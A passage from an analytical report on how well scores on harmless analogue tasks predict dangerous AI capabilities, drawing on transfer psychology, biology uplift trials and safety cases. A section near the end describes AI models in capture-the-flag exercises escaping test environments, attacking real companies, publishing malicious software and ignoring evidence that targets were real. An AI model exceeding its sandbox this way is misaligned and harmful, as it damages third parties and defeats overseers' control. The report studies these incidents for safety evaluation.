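All these figures assume that the new model is a typical member of the group used to calculate the correlation. Suppose its developer has used a form of unlearning that lowers its analogue score from 0.5 to −1 but leaves its ability at the target unchanged. With a correlation of 0.9, its expected ability at the target is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the chance that it is over the line is about 85 per cent, not the 2 per cent given by the table for a score of −1. Fine-tuning a weak model on the target task alone would also make the table's estimate too low.

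A high correlation doesn't protect against this, because it comes from models whose developers mostly trained both skills in similar ways. Nobody has a set of models' scores on the real dangerous task either, so testers would have to use a correlation between harmless tests and hope that it applies.

### Are models more predictable than people?

The median correlation of 0.73 for models is far higher than the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between a doctor's results on different cases. Much of this apparent difference in consistency arises because a medical case is one task, while a benchmark score is an average over many questions. By the Spearman–Brown formula, two benchmarks of 100 questions each from the same domain would correlate at 0.73 even if single questions correlated at less than 0.03.

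The fairer comparison is with batteries of mental tests, where the first component explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people and usually more in models. That difference is smaller, and some of it arises because the tables include such a wide range of models. A small model from 2023 differs more from a leading one from 2026 than people who take the same mental tests differ from one another.

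The general factor probably also has different causes in people and AI models. In models, the causes include size, training text and the developer's decision to improve many skills together. The developer can also weaken a model in a single subject, by filtering the data or by unlearning, and leave its other abilities much as they were. Nobody can do this to a medical student, so psychologists who use one test to predict another seldom have to consider whether somebody has deliberately altered only one of the two abilities.

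## Measuring how alike two tasks are

Calling two tasks "near" or "far" helps predict transfer only if we can measure the distance between them before seeing the results. *Transfer*, a National Academies review chapter on training, describes experiments in which how similar the tasks looked would have been a poor predictor of transfer.

In one experiment, people who spoke both English and German said the same sentence twelve times, as fast as they could. They then said it in the other language just as fast as on their last attempt, although the words and mouth movements were different. In another experiment, people spent twelve sessions checking sums with letters, such as A + 2 = C. At first, each extra step through the alphabet added about half a second. By the end it added less than a twentieth of a second, probably because they had memorised the answers. When the experimenters switched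 to ten new letters, each step added nearly as much time as it had at the beginning.

### Skills as lists of rules

To count what two tasks have in common, Mark Singley and John Anderson wrote out each skill as a list of *production rules*, which are instructions of the form "if this is the situation, then do that". For the text editor Emacs, one rule might be: if the goal is to delete a line and the cursor is on that line, then press control-k. The predicted transfer to a new task is

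number of the new task's rules that the person already knows ÷ number of rules in the new task.

Suppose a library's new catalogue program takes 20 rules to operate, and a librarian knows 15 of them from the old program. Predicted transfer is 15 ÷ 20 = 75 per cent. Now suppose the old program takes 30 rules. Somebody who moves from the new program to the old one already knows 15 rules but has another 15 to learn, so predicted transfer is 15 ÷ 30 = 50 per cent. Such a difference in the number of rules could also explain the asymmetry that Fu and colleagues found between memory tasks.

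Direction matters in an analogue test too. If the analogue requires 20 rules, the target requires 30, and they share 15, a model might fail the analogue because of one of the five rules the target doesn't need. It might also pass the analogue but fail the target because of one of the 15 rules the analogue never tested. A single similarity score would hide the difference between these two problems.

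Singley and Anderson tested their predictions on students from a secretarial school who had never used a text editor. For six days, three hours a day, the students typed in corrections that the experimenters had marked on printed pages. Some used Emacs, which shows a page of text on the screen, for all six days. The others spent four days on older editors that show one line at a time (ED, EDT or both) and then switched to Emacs. In their 1989 book, Singley and Anderson simulated editing in all three programs with 107 rules, some of which the programs shared.

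They measured transfer by comparing practice on a different editor with the same amount of practice on the editor in question:

(first-day time − time after practising another editor) ÷ (first-day time − time after practising the same editor).

Beginners took 115 seconds per correction in ED. People who had spent two days on EDT took 46 seconds when they first used ED, and people who had used ED all along took 44. Practice on EDT therefore saved 69 seconds per correction and practice on ED saved 71, so transfer was 69 ÷ 71, or 97 per cent.

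Taatgen (2013), in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*, compares the predictions with the results, counting only the time people spent planning, not typing. The last column comes from Taatgen's own model.

| Part of the work | Switch | Observed transfer | Predicted from shared rules | Predicted by Taatgen's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the line | ED to EDT | 87% | 68% | 81% |
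| Finding the line | EDT to ED | 91% | 75% | 90% |
| Finding the line | ED or EDT to Emacs | 61% | 39% | 66% |
| Changing the line | ED to EDT | 105% | 90% | 90% |
| Changing the line | EDT to ED | 99% | 85% | 92% |
| Changing the line | ED or EDT to Emacs | 62% | 27% | 57% |

Counting rules correctly predicted more transfer between the two line editors than from either of them to Emacs. It also correctly predicted whether transfer would be slightly greater from ED to EDT or from EDT to ED, though differences that small could be due to chance. But all six predictions were too low, and for changing a line in Emacs the observed transfer was more than twice the prediction. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) reports a separate experiment in which a similar model successfully predicted training times for two screen editors that differed only in the structure of their commands.

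Taatgen thinks the rules were too large. The command to delete a line is control-k in Emacs, a full stop and *d* in ED, and plain *d* in EDT. Someone counting whole rules might treat these as three different rules, although only the keys differ. Taatgen's model breaks rules into much smaller steps, such as copying an item into memory or comparing two items, and keeps details like the choice of key separate. Its predictions were off by six or seven percentage points on average, while predictions based on whole rules were off by 20. But the results had been public for 28 years when Taatgen published the model, so these were not predictions of unknown results.

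Dividing tasks into smaller steps can also make very different tasks look alike. In Taatgen's account, counting from 2 to 5 resembles working out whether a canary is an animal. In both, a person fetches the next item in a chain (3, 4, 5 or bird, animal), checks whether it is the one they want, and if not, repeats. Someone comparing whole rules would find nothing in common between the tasks. But with small enough steps, every task would overlap with every other, just as all the programs on a computer use the same few machine instructions. We can only tell which step size is right by testing which one predicts transfer best.

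A detailed enough list can also separate tasks that look the same. The National Academies describe people who learned to work out what functions do in the programming language LISP. These learners got better at working out other functions but no better at writing them, and people who had learned to write functions showed the opposite pattern. Similarly, a multiple-choice test of whether a model can recognise a correct laboratory procedure may be a poor guide to whether it can write one.

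Nobody can yet list the rules inside a large language model as Singley and Anderson did for a typist. A tester can list the steps a task seems to require, but the model may do the task differently, as the coding agents did with unfamiliar programming languages.

### Nine kinds of distance

The psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) that the long dispute over far transfer had made little progress because researchers were comparing "apples and oranges". Two tasks can be close in one respect and far apart in another, so Barnett and Ceci proposed nine dimensions for comparing them. The first three in the table describe the content (what the person carries over), and the other six describe the context. The last column applies all nine to a model that has solved a capture-the-flag challenge and might be used to attack a company's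 network.

| Dimension | What can differ | The challenge compared with the real network |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | A fixed procedure or a general principle | A standard technique may solve the challenge but need reworking for the network |
| Performance change | Speed, accuracy or approach | The challenge counts only success, while a real attacker also wants to avoid notice |
| Memory demands | Whether people must choose the method or only carry it out | The challenge is known to have a solution, while the network may have no usable flaw |
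| Knowledge domain | The subject | Both are computer security, but the network may run unusual equipment |
| Physical context | The place | No clear difference for a model |
| Temporal context | The time since learning | No clear difference for a model |
| Functional context | The purpose, such as study or play | An exercise, and a crime |
| Social context | Working alone or with others | The model works alone on the challenge, but an attacker may give it hints |
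| Modality | Writing, speech, handiwork and so on | Typed commands in both |

Time since learning has no clear counterpart in a model, because its parameters don't change between training and use unless a developer trains it further, which can overwrite what it learned. Physical place is also hard to translate. The nearest equivalent may be the software that connects the model to its tools, which can affect its performance a good deal. Purpose has a rough counterpart, since a model may refuse a task that looks like a crime but carry it out when it is presented as an exercise. The score would then reflect the model's willingness as well as its ability.

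The nine dimensions make a useful checklist, but they have no common unit, so a tester cannot use them to judge whether a change of subject matters more than a change of purpose, or whether three small differences add up to a large one. Barnett and Ceci concluded that substantial evidence existed for transfer under some conditions, but that researchers had not tested the critical conditions for many key questions. They also thought it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. Sala and colleagues later estimated one at about zero, though only for cognitive training.

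### Profiles of demands and abilities

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a newer method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). It rates the demands of a question from 0 to 5 or more on each of 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how long the task would take a competent person and how unlikely it is that the question has appeared in books or online. A separate figure records how hard it is to guess the answer.

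Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions and examples of each level. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding hundreds of hard questions to the test would lower the model's average score but leave this figure about the same.

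The ratings can help predict when a model will fail. If a question needs level 4 in logic and the model's logic ability is 2, the model will probably get the question wrong, however strong it is in chemistry. For more exact predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to estimate the model's chance of success from a question's ratings.

They judged these predictions by *AUROC*, which is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question that the model answered correctly than to one that it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives averages for the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones. For comparison, the last column is for a language model that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of the questions.

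| Questions to predict | From ADeLe ratings | From the text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of the program's training | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of its training | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings predicted success no better than the text did on familiar tasks, but their predictions worsened less on unfamiliar ones. Prediction scores for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, fell more than average, from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think one reason is that they had too few questions hard enough for o1 to fail. Success rates over many questions were easier to predict than individual answers. On new benchmarks, the predicted chances of success differed from the actual rates by about four percentage points on average.

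Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, puts the accuracy of predictions on new tasks at about 88 per cent for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions. Accuracy and AUROC can differ widely. Since o1 answered 84 per cent of the questions correctly, a program that always predicted success for o1 would be right 84 per cent of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

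ADeLe is useful to safety testers because somebody can rate a dangerous task from a description without anyone carrying it out. They could then compare its profile with that of the harmless analogue and see, for instance, that the analogue demands much less planning. Comparing names alone can mislead. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90 per cent on one test of "reasoning" and below 15 per cent on another that demands more.

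But two tasks with the same profile can differ in how much hazardous knowledge they require. ADeLe has a single scale for all the natural sciences, so a question about ordinary genetics and one about a dangerous virus could both be at level 4. A model trained on text with hazardous material filtered out might answer the first and fail the second. The scale for unusual questions would reflect some of this difference, because hazardous details are often rare in public sources, but it does not show what a developer has removed from a particular model's training text.

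The first version also covered only written questions, not long tasks with tools. The ADeLe Team acknowledged in 2026 that much stronger models and agents had appeared since. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) applies a related idea to agents. A program trained on results from 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks, including some in computer security, estimates a task's difficulty from its description and other information available before any attempt.

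### A similarity index for safety tests

Vaccaro and colleagues propose an index specifically for comparing a harmless task with a dangerous one. Experts would rate each task on 18 dimensions. Four describe its mental demands, six the knowledge it needs, four the resources, and four the risk, such as how easily others could detect the activity. The formula in the paper's appendix amounts to

*S* = Σ *w a b* ÷ (Σ *w a* × Σ *w b*),

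where *a* and *b* are the two tasks' ratings on a dimension, *w* is the weight of that dimension, and Σ means adding up over all 18.

In the paper's example, the analogue is to design a protocol for making a harmless protein, and the target is to plan how to acquire biological materials that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Vaccaro and colleagues give a similarity of 0.78. They then convert it into the chance that the analogue is valid, using

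chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.75 + 1.59 × *S*)),

which comes to 0.88. They made up the ratings and the numbers 0.75 and 1.59 to illustrate the method, and say that researchers would have to work out the details by experiment. With these numbers, even two tasks with a similarity of zero would have a 68 per cent chance of counting as a valid pair.

The formula has a more basic fault. Weights should express how important the dimensions are relative to one another, so doubling all of them should change nothing. Here it doubles the top of the fraction and quadruples the bottom, which halves the similarity. Using the paper's own ratings, a weight of 1 on every dimension gives

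5.42 ÷ (9 × 10) = 0.06,

and a weight of 2 gives 0.03. Equal weights that add up to 1 give 1.08. The paper mentions special weights for biosecurity but does not list them, so readers cannot reproduce the 0.78.

A standard measure called *cosine similarity* avoids the problem. Its weighted version is

Σ *w a b* ÷ √(Σ *w a*² × Σ *w b*²).

Doubling all the weights now leaves the score unchanged, because it doubles both the numerator and the denominator, and a task compared with itself always scores 1. With equal weights, the example scores 0.90. The two tasks are almost identical on the 14 dimensions other than risk, scoring 0.99, but they score only 0.65 on the four risk dimensions. If each risk dimension counts five times as much as each of the others, the overall score falls to 0.78, which matches the published figure, though nothing in the paper indicates that its researchers used these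 weights.

The corrected formula still depends on good ratings. The example rates designing a laboratory protocol and planning how to obtain materials only 0.1 apart on each of the six kinds of knowledge, although they are rather different kinds of work. The index is also the same in both directions, so it would not distinguish skills that only the analogue needs from skills that only the target needs.

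The main text and appendix also set different standards for a valid analogue. The main text requires an *R*² above 0.25 on similar tasks that the researchers did not use to make the prediction. In simple cases *R*² is the square of the correlation, so the correlation must be above 0.5. The appendix recommends a minimum *correlation* of 0.25, which is an *R*² of only about 0.06. The 88 per cent in the example is the chance of meeting this lower standard.

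The difference is large enough to affect a decision. In the earlier example of a model that scored one standard deviation below average on its analogue, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 28 to 40 per cent if the correlation is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

### Finding out which differences matter

In Vaccaro and colleagues' example, the measured similarity of the two tasks depends mostly on how much weight the risk dimensions get. If those dimensions only describe a task's consequences, they may have little to do with whether a model can do it, and the tasks are nearly identical. But if doing a task that others can easily detect takes skill at hiding, the difference matters a great deal. Researchers can't tell which is true from the ratings alone and need to know how people or models perform on both tasks.

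The validation protocol in the appendix does require this. Its first step is to measure how much a model helps people with the analogue and with the target, for many pairs of tasks. But if researchers could safely measure how much a model helps with the dangerous task, they would hardly need the analogue. The protocol would also need results from several models for each pair, because a single result on each task doesn't give a correlation. There is far too little data available to estimate 18 weights. Vaccaro and colleagues' review lists nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks, and only one of them has released its data.

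The main text suggests getting around this by first showing that the analogue predicts performance on similar tasks, and only then extending the conclusion to less similar targets. Zhou and colleagues did something similar by leaving out whole benchmarks, and the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.75. But all their benchmarks were harmless. Singley and Anderson could also check their predictions directly because ED, EDT and Emacs were all safe. Weights that work for pairs of harmless tasks may fail when developers have filtered out the material on one task because it is dangerous.

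Testers can at least check a similarity index on pairs of harmless tasks that differ in roughly the way the analogue and target seem to. They should fix the ratings and weights before anyone sees the scores, so that nobody can adjust the distance to fit them. If the index doesn't predict the results for these pairs, testers have no reason to trust it for the dangerous task. If it does, they have more reason to use it, but they still have to account for hazard-specific knowledge separately.

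## Comparing test scores with laboratory work and real computer systems

Researchers cannot safely carry out Vaccaro and colleagues' validation protocol for the worst dangers, but a few studies do more than compare one benchmark with another. In biology, researchers have let novices use models in a real laboratory. In computer security, models that were supposed to be doing exercises have broken into real companies' systems.

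A high score on a biology benchmark may overstate how much a model would help with a real attempt, for three reasons. Knowing how a procedure works is different from carrying it out with living cells (the gap from *screen to bench*). A novice may ask the model poor questions or believe its wrong answers (the gap from *model alone to person with model*). A dangerous organism may require skills that a safe one does not (the gap from *harmless to harmful organism*).

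### Eight weeks at the bench

In the summer of 2025, Active Site ran a trial that tested novices' laboratory work and their use of the models together. The participants, mostly undergraduates, received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The core sequence consisted of three of the five tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the harmless virus.

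| Outcome | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among the 128 who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The group without models had one more person complete the core sequence than the group with models, a difference too small to mean anything. The group with models did better at growing cells. If the models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figure is 2.5 per cent. But Hong and colleagues compared the groups on several tasks, which makes it more likely that one comparison would look significant by chance.

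Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues decided afterwards to combine the data from all five tasks. They estimate that the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or increased it more than twofold, though some increase is more likely than not.

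The trial was the largest of its kind but still too small for such a difficult sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had expected 12 and 27 per cent. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, to about 17 per cent. Active Site says that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is reasonable if "large" means at least a tripling.

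People's progress showed signs of a smaller benefit, which a tester who counted only completed sequences would have missed. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks that followed a preliminary pipetting exercise into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models reached each of 21 steps. That group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists reasons why laboratory trials can overestimate or underestimate how much a model would help an attacker. The estimate may be too high if the stand-in task is too simple, or if the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain. It may be too low because real attackers could have more time and stronger motivation. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory but allowed only eight weeks, so both kinds of error are possible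 in its trial.

Such trials are slow but not especially expensive. METR reports that this one cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. It puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, at $2.9 million. The delay matters more than the money, because developers had already released newer models by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026.

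The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a large laboratory study that the Forum is funding with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. This appears to be Hong and colleagues' trial, since they name the same two funders and the design matches, so it should not count as a second result. The earlier pilot at Los Alamos had only ten participants.

### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

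One explanation for the disappointing result is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people gain from practice and find hard to put into words. A beginner may still handle cells badly after a model has described how to do it.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked this explanation against the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on the DNA task, where people first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which needs no manual skill.

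In the original analysis, 56 people in the group with models had requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them (21 per cent) went on to assemble the DNA correctly. This rate understates success at the bench, because many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench among those 29 was 41 per cent.

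The true figure for the whole group may be lower than 41 per cent, because people who chose the right pieces may also have done the manual work more carefully. But in their last attempt, 31 of the 60 people who requested any materials used a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. The models had often given them wrong advice.

Hong and colleagues had chosen these models partly because they scored well on benchmarks that included questions about assembling DNA. The benchmarks therefore predicted results poorly even for a step that people do entirely on a computer. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, whereas novices may leave out something important and not notice when the answer is wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 handled poorly written prompts much worse than those from 2026, and made several serious mistakes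 that the newer models no longer make. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger benefit even if novices' manual skills are no better.

The trial also gives some reason to doubt that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of those with only the internet succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows what a procedure should look like. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills, so society should not rely on attackers' inexperience to protect it. Still, only 9 of the 153 participants completed the core sequence, so some obstacle stopped nearly everyone for at least eight weeks.

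Professional scientists also get less help from AI with laboratory work than with their other work, according to a survey Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Scientists already have the manual skills that novices lack, so inexperience cannot fully explain the difference.

This may be partly because laboratory work involves decisions that most benchmarks leave out. For *LabBench*, a different test from LAB-Bench, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five models the records of real laboratories and asked what experiment to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Gick and Holyoak's participants also had knowledge that they didn't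 use until someone gave them a hint.

The score of 41 per cent may be too low, because Reilly and colleagues graded the models against what the laboratory had decided, and another experiment might have been just as sensible. The test also included only 20 decisions, and each model attempted each decision once.

Benchmarks can also make laboratory work look tidier than it is. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that many benchmarks use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which may be clearer than what a researcher sees day to day. One part of LAB-Bench asks models to find errors that its makers inserted into published procedures. Epoch AI objects that an attacker could look up the correct procedure, and that the inserted errors may not resemble real ones.

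### Novices working only on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes another trial of novices, this one without laboratory work. The researchers gave 57 people questions and programming tasks from eight biology benchmarks. Some could use several models, and others had only the internet. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

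Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 to 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy with models was about 3.4 times as high as without them.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices using AI models scored 27.7 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for novices without them and 22.2 per cent for experts without them. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their score.

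Novices using the models often scored lower than the models did alone. On a test of molecular biology, the novices scored 25.3 per cent and the models alone scored 49.2 per cent. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 42.2 and 60.5 per cent. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where novices with models beat every model alone. That result is less reliable because a few participants had found the questions online.

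Zhang and colleagues suggest that the novices trusted the models too little, since people who deferred to them more tended to score higher. Hong and colleagues worry instead that novices can't tell when a model is wrong. Both may be right. Deferring to a model helps on questions where it usually does better than a novice, but in Active Site's trial many people spent their time on DNA that could never have fitted together.

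Models did not measurably improve novices' scores on one long virology task. Novices with models scored 53.4 per cent and those without scored 58.2 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everybody the paper that described the method, so the novices did not have to find the information themselves. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. But the result suggests that a model's benefit depends on what other materials people have, and a tester who gives both groups good written guidance could conclude that a model is of little use.

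The models in this trial were from much the same generation as those in Active Site's, and some, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were in both. The difference between the increase of 3.4 times on a computer and 1.4 times in the laboratory is not necessarily due to bench work, because the size of a ratio depends on the starting point. In the laboratory, more than 55 per cent of the people with only the internet succeeded at growing cells, so even a perfect model could have multiplied that rate by no more than 1.8. The people in Zhang and colleagues' trial started at 5 per cent and had far more room to improve.

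Epoch AI noticed a similar problem in a trial by Anthropic, in which some people used Claude Opus 4 and others used only the internet to plan how to acquire biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement over the internet-only group. That group scored 25 per cent, so the threshold was 125 per cent. No model could have reached it unless scores could exceed 100 per cent, and Anthropic did not publish the scale.

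### Giving the work to a robot

If novices struggle partly because they lack manual skill, a robot might remove that part of the difficulty. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks: designing pieces of DNA, getting a DNA order past the checks that suppliers use to catch dangerous requests, and writing a program for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. Every model beat the median human expert on all three. Two models wrote a correct robot program in all ten attempts, but the models did worse at getting past the checks, a task with no published method to follow. Several models refused that task entirely, so their results don't show whether they could do it.

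The experts averaged only 20 per cent on the robot task. All of them had experience in biology and programming, and many could presumably have assembled the DNA by hand. An expert who struggles to write the program may still be very good at the lab work, so a model that beats experts on this task isn't necessarily better at assembling DNA.

Liu and colleagues then ran programs written by one model, o4-mini-high, on a real robot with harmless DNA. A human assistant sent the model photographs of the robot and told it where the materials were. All three experiments produced the right DNA, a higher success rate than the model had achieved in simulation, so the simulated test had underestimated the model. The model probably did better because the assistant sent back every error message until the program ran, whereas in simulation the model did not always check its own work.

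Three successes are encouraging but few. If the true success rate were only 30 per cent, three successes in a row would still happen nearly 3 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues also tested only one routine procedure, using a commercial kit, and gave the model the manufacturer's instructions. The model didn't have to decide what to make or work out why a batch of cells had died.

### A harmless virus and a harmful one

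| Study | Real laboratory work | Novices using the model | Dangerous organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Yes | Only in written questions |
| Liu and colleagues, robot experiments | Yes, by a robot | No | No |

None of these researchers tested whether success with a harmless organism carries over to a dangerous one. Some of the work is common to both. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, reports a Google DeepMind researcher's comment that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". But tasks that share information can still differ in difficulty, and the harmless virus is simpler to build than influenza.

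To keep their studies safe, researchers have to give up one kind of realism or another. Anthropic's planning trial covered a dangerous subject but involved no laboratory work, while Active Site tested real laboratory work on harmless tasks. Anyone combining the results still has to guess how a good plan and good bench work would go together. Active Site also used models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so its results don't show how often a publicly available model would refuse to help.

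In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future repeat of the trial found that models multiplied success by five. They therefore expected a large effect in the laboratory to produce a much smaller one outside it. This is informed opinion, and nobody has measured the relationship.

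### From exercises to real companies

The four incidents that Anthropic had disclosed by September 2026 are more direct evidence that skills used in an exercise can also work outside it. All four began as capture-the-flag challenges, and in each one the model gained access to real systems through an internet connection that should not have been there.

In one case, a real company had the same name as the fictional target, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked it in four separate runs, obtaining passwords and access to a database. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then used what it gained to enter a security company's systems. In a third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

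Anthropic reports that in the first three cases the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. The incidents therefore show that models can attack real systems that are poorly protected, but they are much weaker evidence that models can attack well-defended ones.

A case at OpenAI involved finding a previously unknown flaw, which is harder than guessing a weak password. According to Anthropic's account, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through the flaw and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data.

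Most of these models said they were still in a simulation, but it is less clear whether they believed this. Anthropic at first accepted that they did, but later concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded considerable evidence that the internet was real. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

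Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the situation. Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. These figures measure willingness to act, not skill at breaking in. Anthropic is cautious about applying them to real systems because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated.

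### Why the counts give no success rate

Anthropic published several large numbers with these incidents, and it is easy to mistake them for attempts at hacking.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 141,006 | Test runs in the July review, in which Claude could have reached the internet |
| About 481 million | Transcripts in a later, wider search, many of them unrelated to hacking |
| 9.2 million | Transcripts from that search that showed possible signs of internet access and got a closer check |
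| 7 | Runs that make up the four incidents |

The July review found six of the seven runs. Six out of 141,006 runs is about 0.004 per cent, but this does not measure how often models succeed against real targets, because in most of those runs the model may never have tried to attack one. Calculating a success rate requires the number of runs in which a model did try, which Anthropic does not give. Six successes would be a rate of 60 per cent if there were 10 such runs, and 1 per cent if there were 600.

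The searches were also for serious incidents. A model that tried a few passwords on a real system and gave up might not have counted as one, so even the list of incidents may omit some failed attempts.

Dividing by the number of systems would not help either. The research model that scanned 9,000 targets was searching for a weak one, which it found, rather than making 9,000 serious attempts. That ability is enough to harm somebody, since many attackers don't care whom they rob. But a government can learn little from this result about whether a model could break into a particular power company.

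Imitation networks are better than real incidents for measuring success rates, because the tester knows the number of attempts. Mythos Preview took over AISI's imitation company network in three of ten attempts, but that network had no defenders. The incidents happened on real networks but don't provide a success rate. Testers could connect the two kinds of evidence by checking whether the models that do best at capture-the-flag challenges also get furthest through imitation networks, including some with active defenders.

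### Why carry-over looks stronger in computer security

The most obvious explanation is that a model types commands in both the exercise and the real attack, and a real computer responds to them just as a practice machine does. If a command fails, the failure usually shows within seconds, and the model can try something else. In Active Site's trial, a model could only give advice. A person then had to carry it out, perhaps wait days for the result, and describe what had happened well enough for the model to help.

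The robot experiments fit this explanation. The model wrote a program, the machine returned clear error messages, and performance was better in the real laboratory than in simulation. This suggests that what matters is whether a model can do and check the work through a computer, or whether the work needs a person's hands and judgment. If so, the gap in biology should shrink as laboratories automate more of their work.

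But the two fields also differ in the kind of evidence available. Active Site counted everyone who tried, including the great majority who failed, while Anthropic searched for cases where models had succeeded. Four novices with models completed the core biology sequence, so someone who heard only about them might think that carry-over was strong in biology too. Without a count of failures in both fields, we can't tell which has the higher success rate.

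Active Site also had a control group, in which five people completed the sequence without any model. The security incidents had no control group, so they show what a model can do by itself but not how much it would add to what an attacker can already do. A person or a simple scanning program might have found the same weak passwords.

Active Site's participants also used older models, from mid-2025, while the security incidents mostly involved models from 2026. The models in those incidents didn't have to work through a novice, which often lowered a model's score in Zhang and colleagues' trial. They could also succeed by finding one weak system, while the biology novices had to complete three particular tasks. Someone with a 50% chance of completing each of three independent tasks would complete all three only one time in eight.

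Researchers could separate some of these explanations by repeating Active Site's trial with current models and adding a group of trained technicians who follow the model's instructions exactly. If the technicians did much better than the novices, the main obstacle would be the novices' skills or how they used the model. If both groups failed at the same steps, the model's advice would be the more likely cause. In a similar computer security experiment, researchers could have novices attack an imitation network, some with a model and some without, and count every attempt.

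## When a low score supports the claim that a model lacks a capability

A developer deciding whether to release a model can rarely wait for an experiment on the scale of Active Site's trial. The developer usually has low scores on harmless tasks and has to judge whether they show the model couldn't do the dangerous task.

### Two published versions of the inability argument

Joshua Clymer and colleagues give a strict version of the argument in *Safety Cases*. A *red team*, a group that plays the attacker, lists ways users or the AI system itself could cause a catastrophe. It then designs analogue tasks so that a system that can't do them can't carry out those plans either. The developer has to show that the system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning reliably brings out what the system can do. The developer must also show that the system won't gain the ability while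 in use, and that the red team is nearly as good as real attackers at finding dangerous plans.

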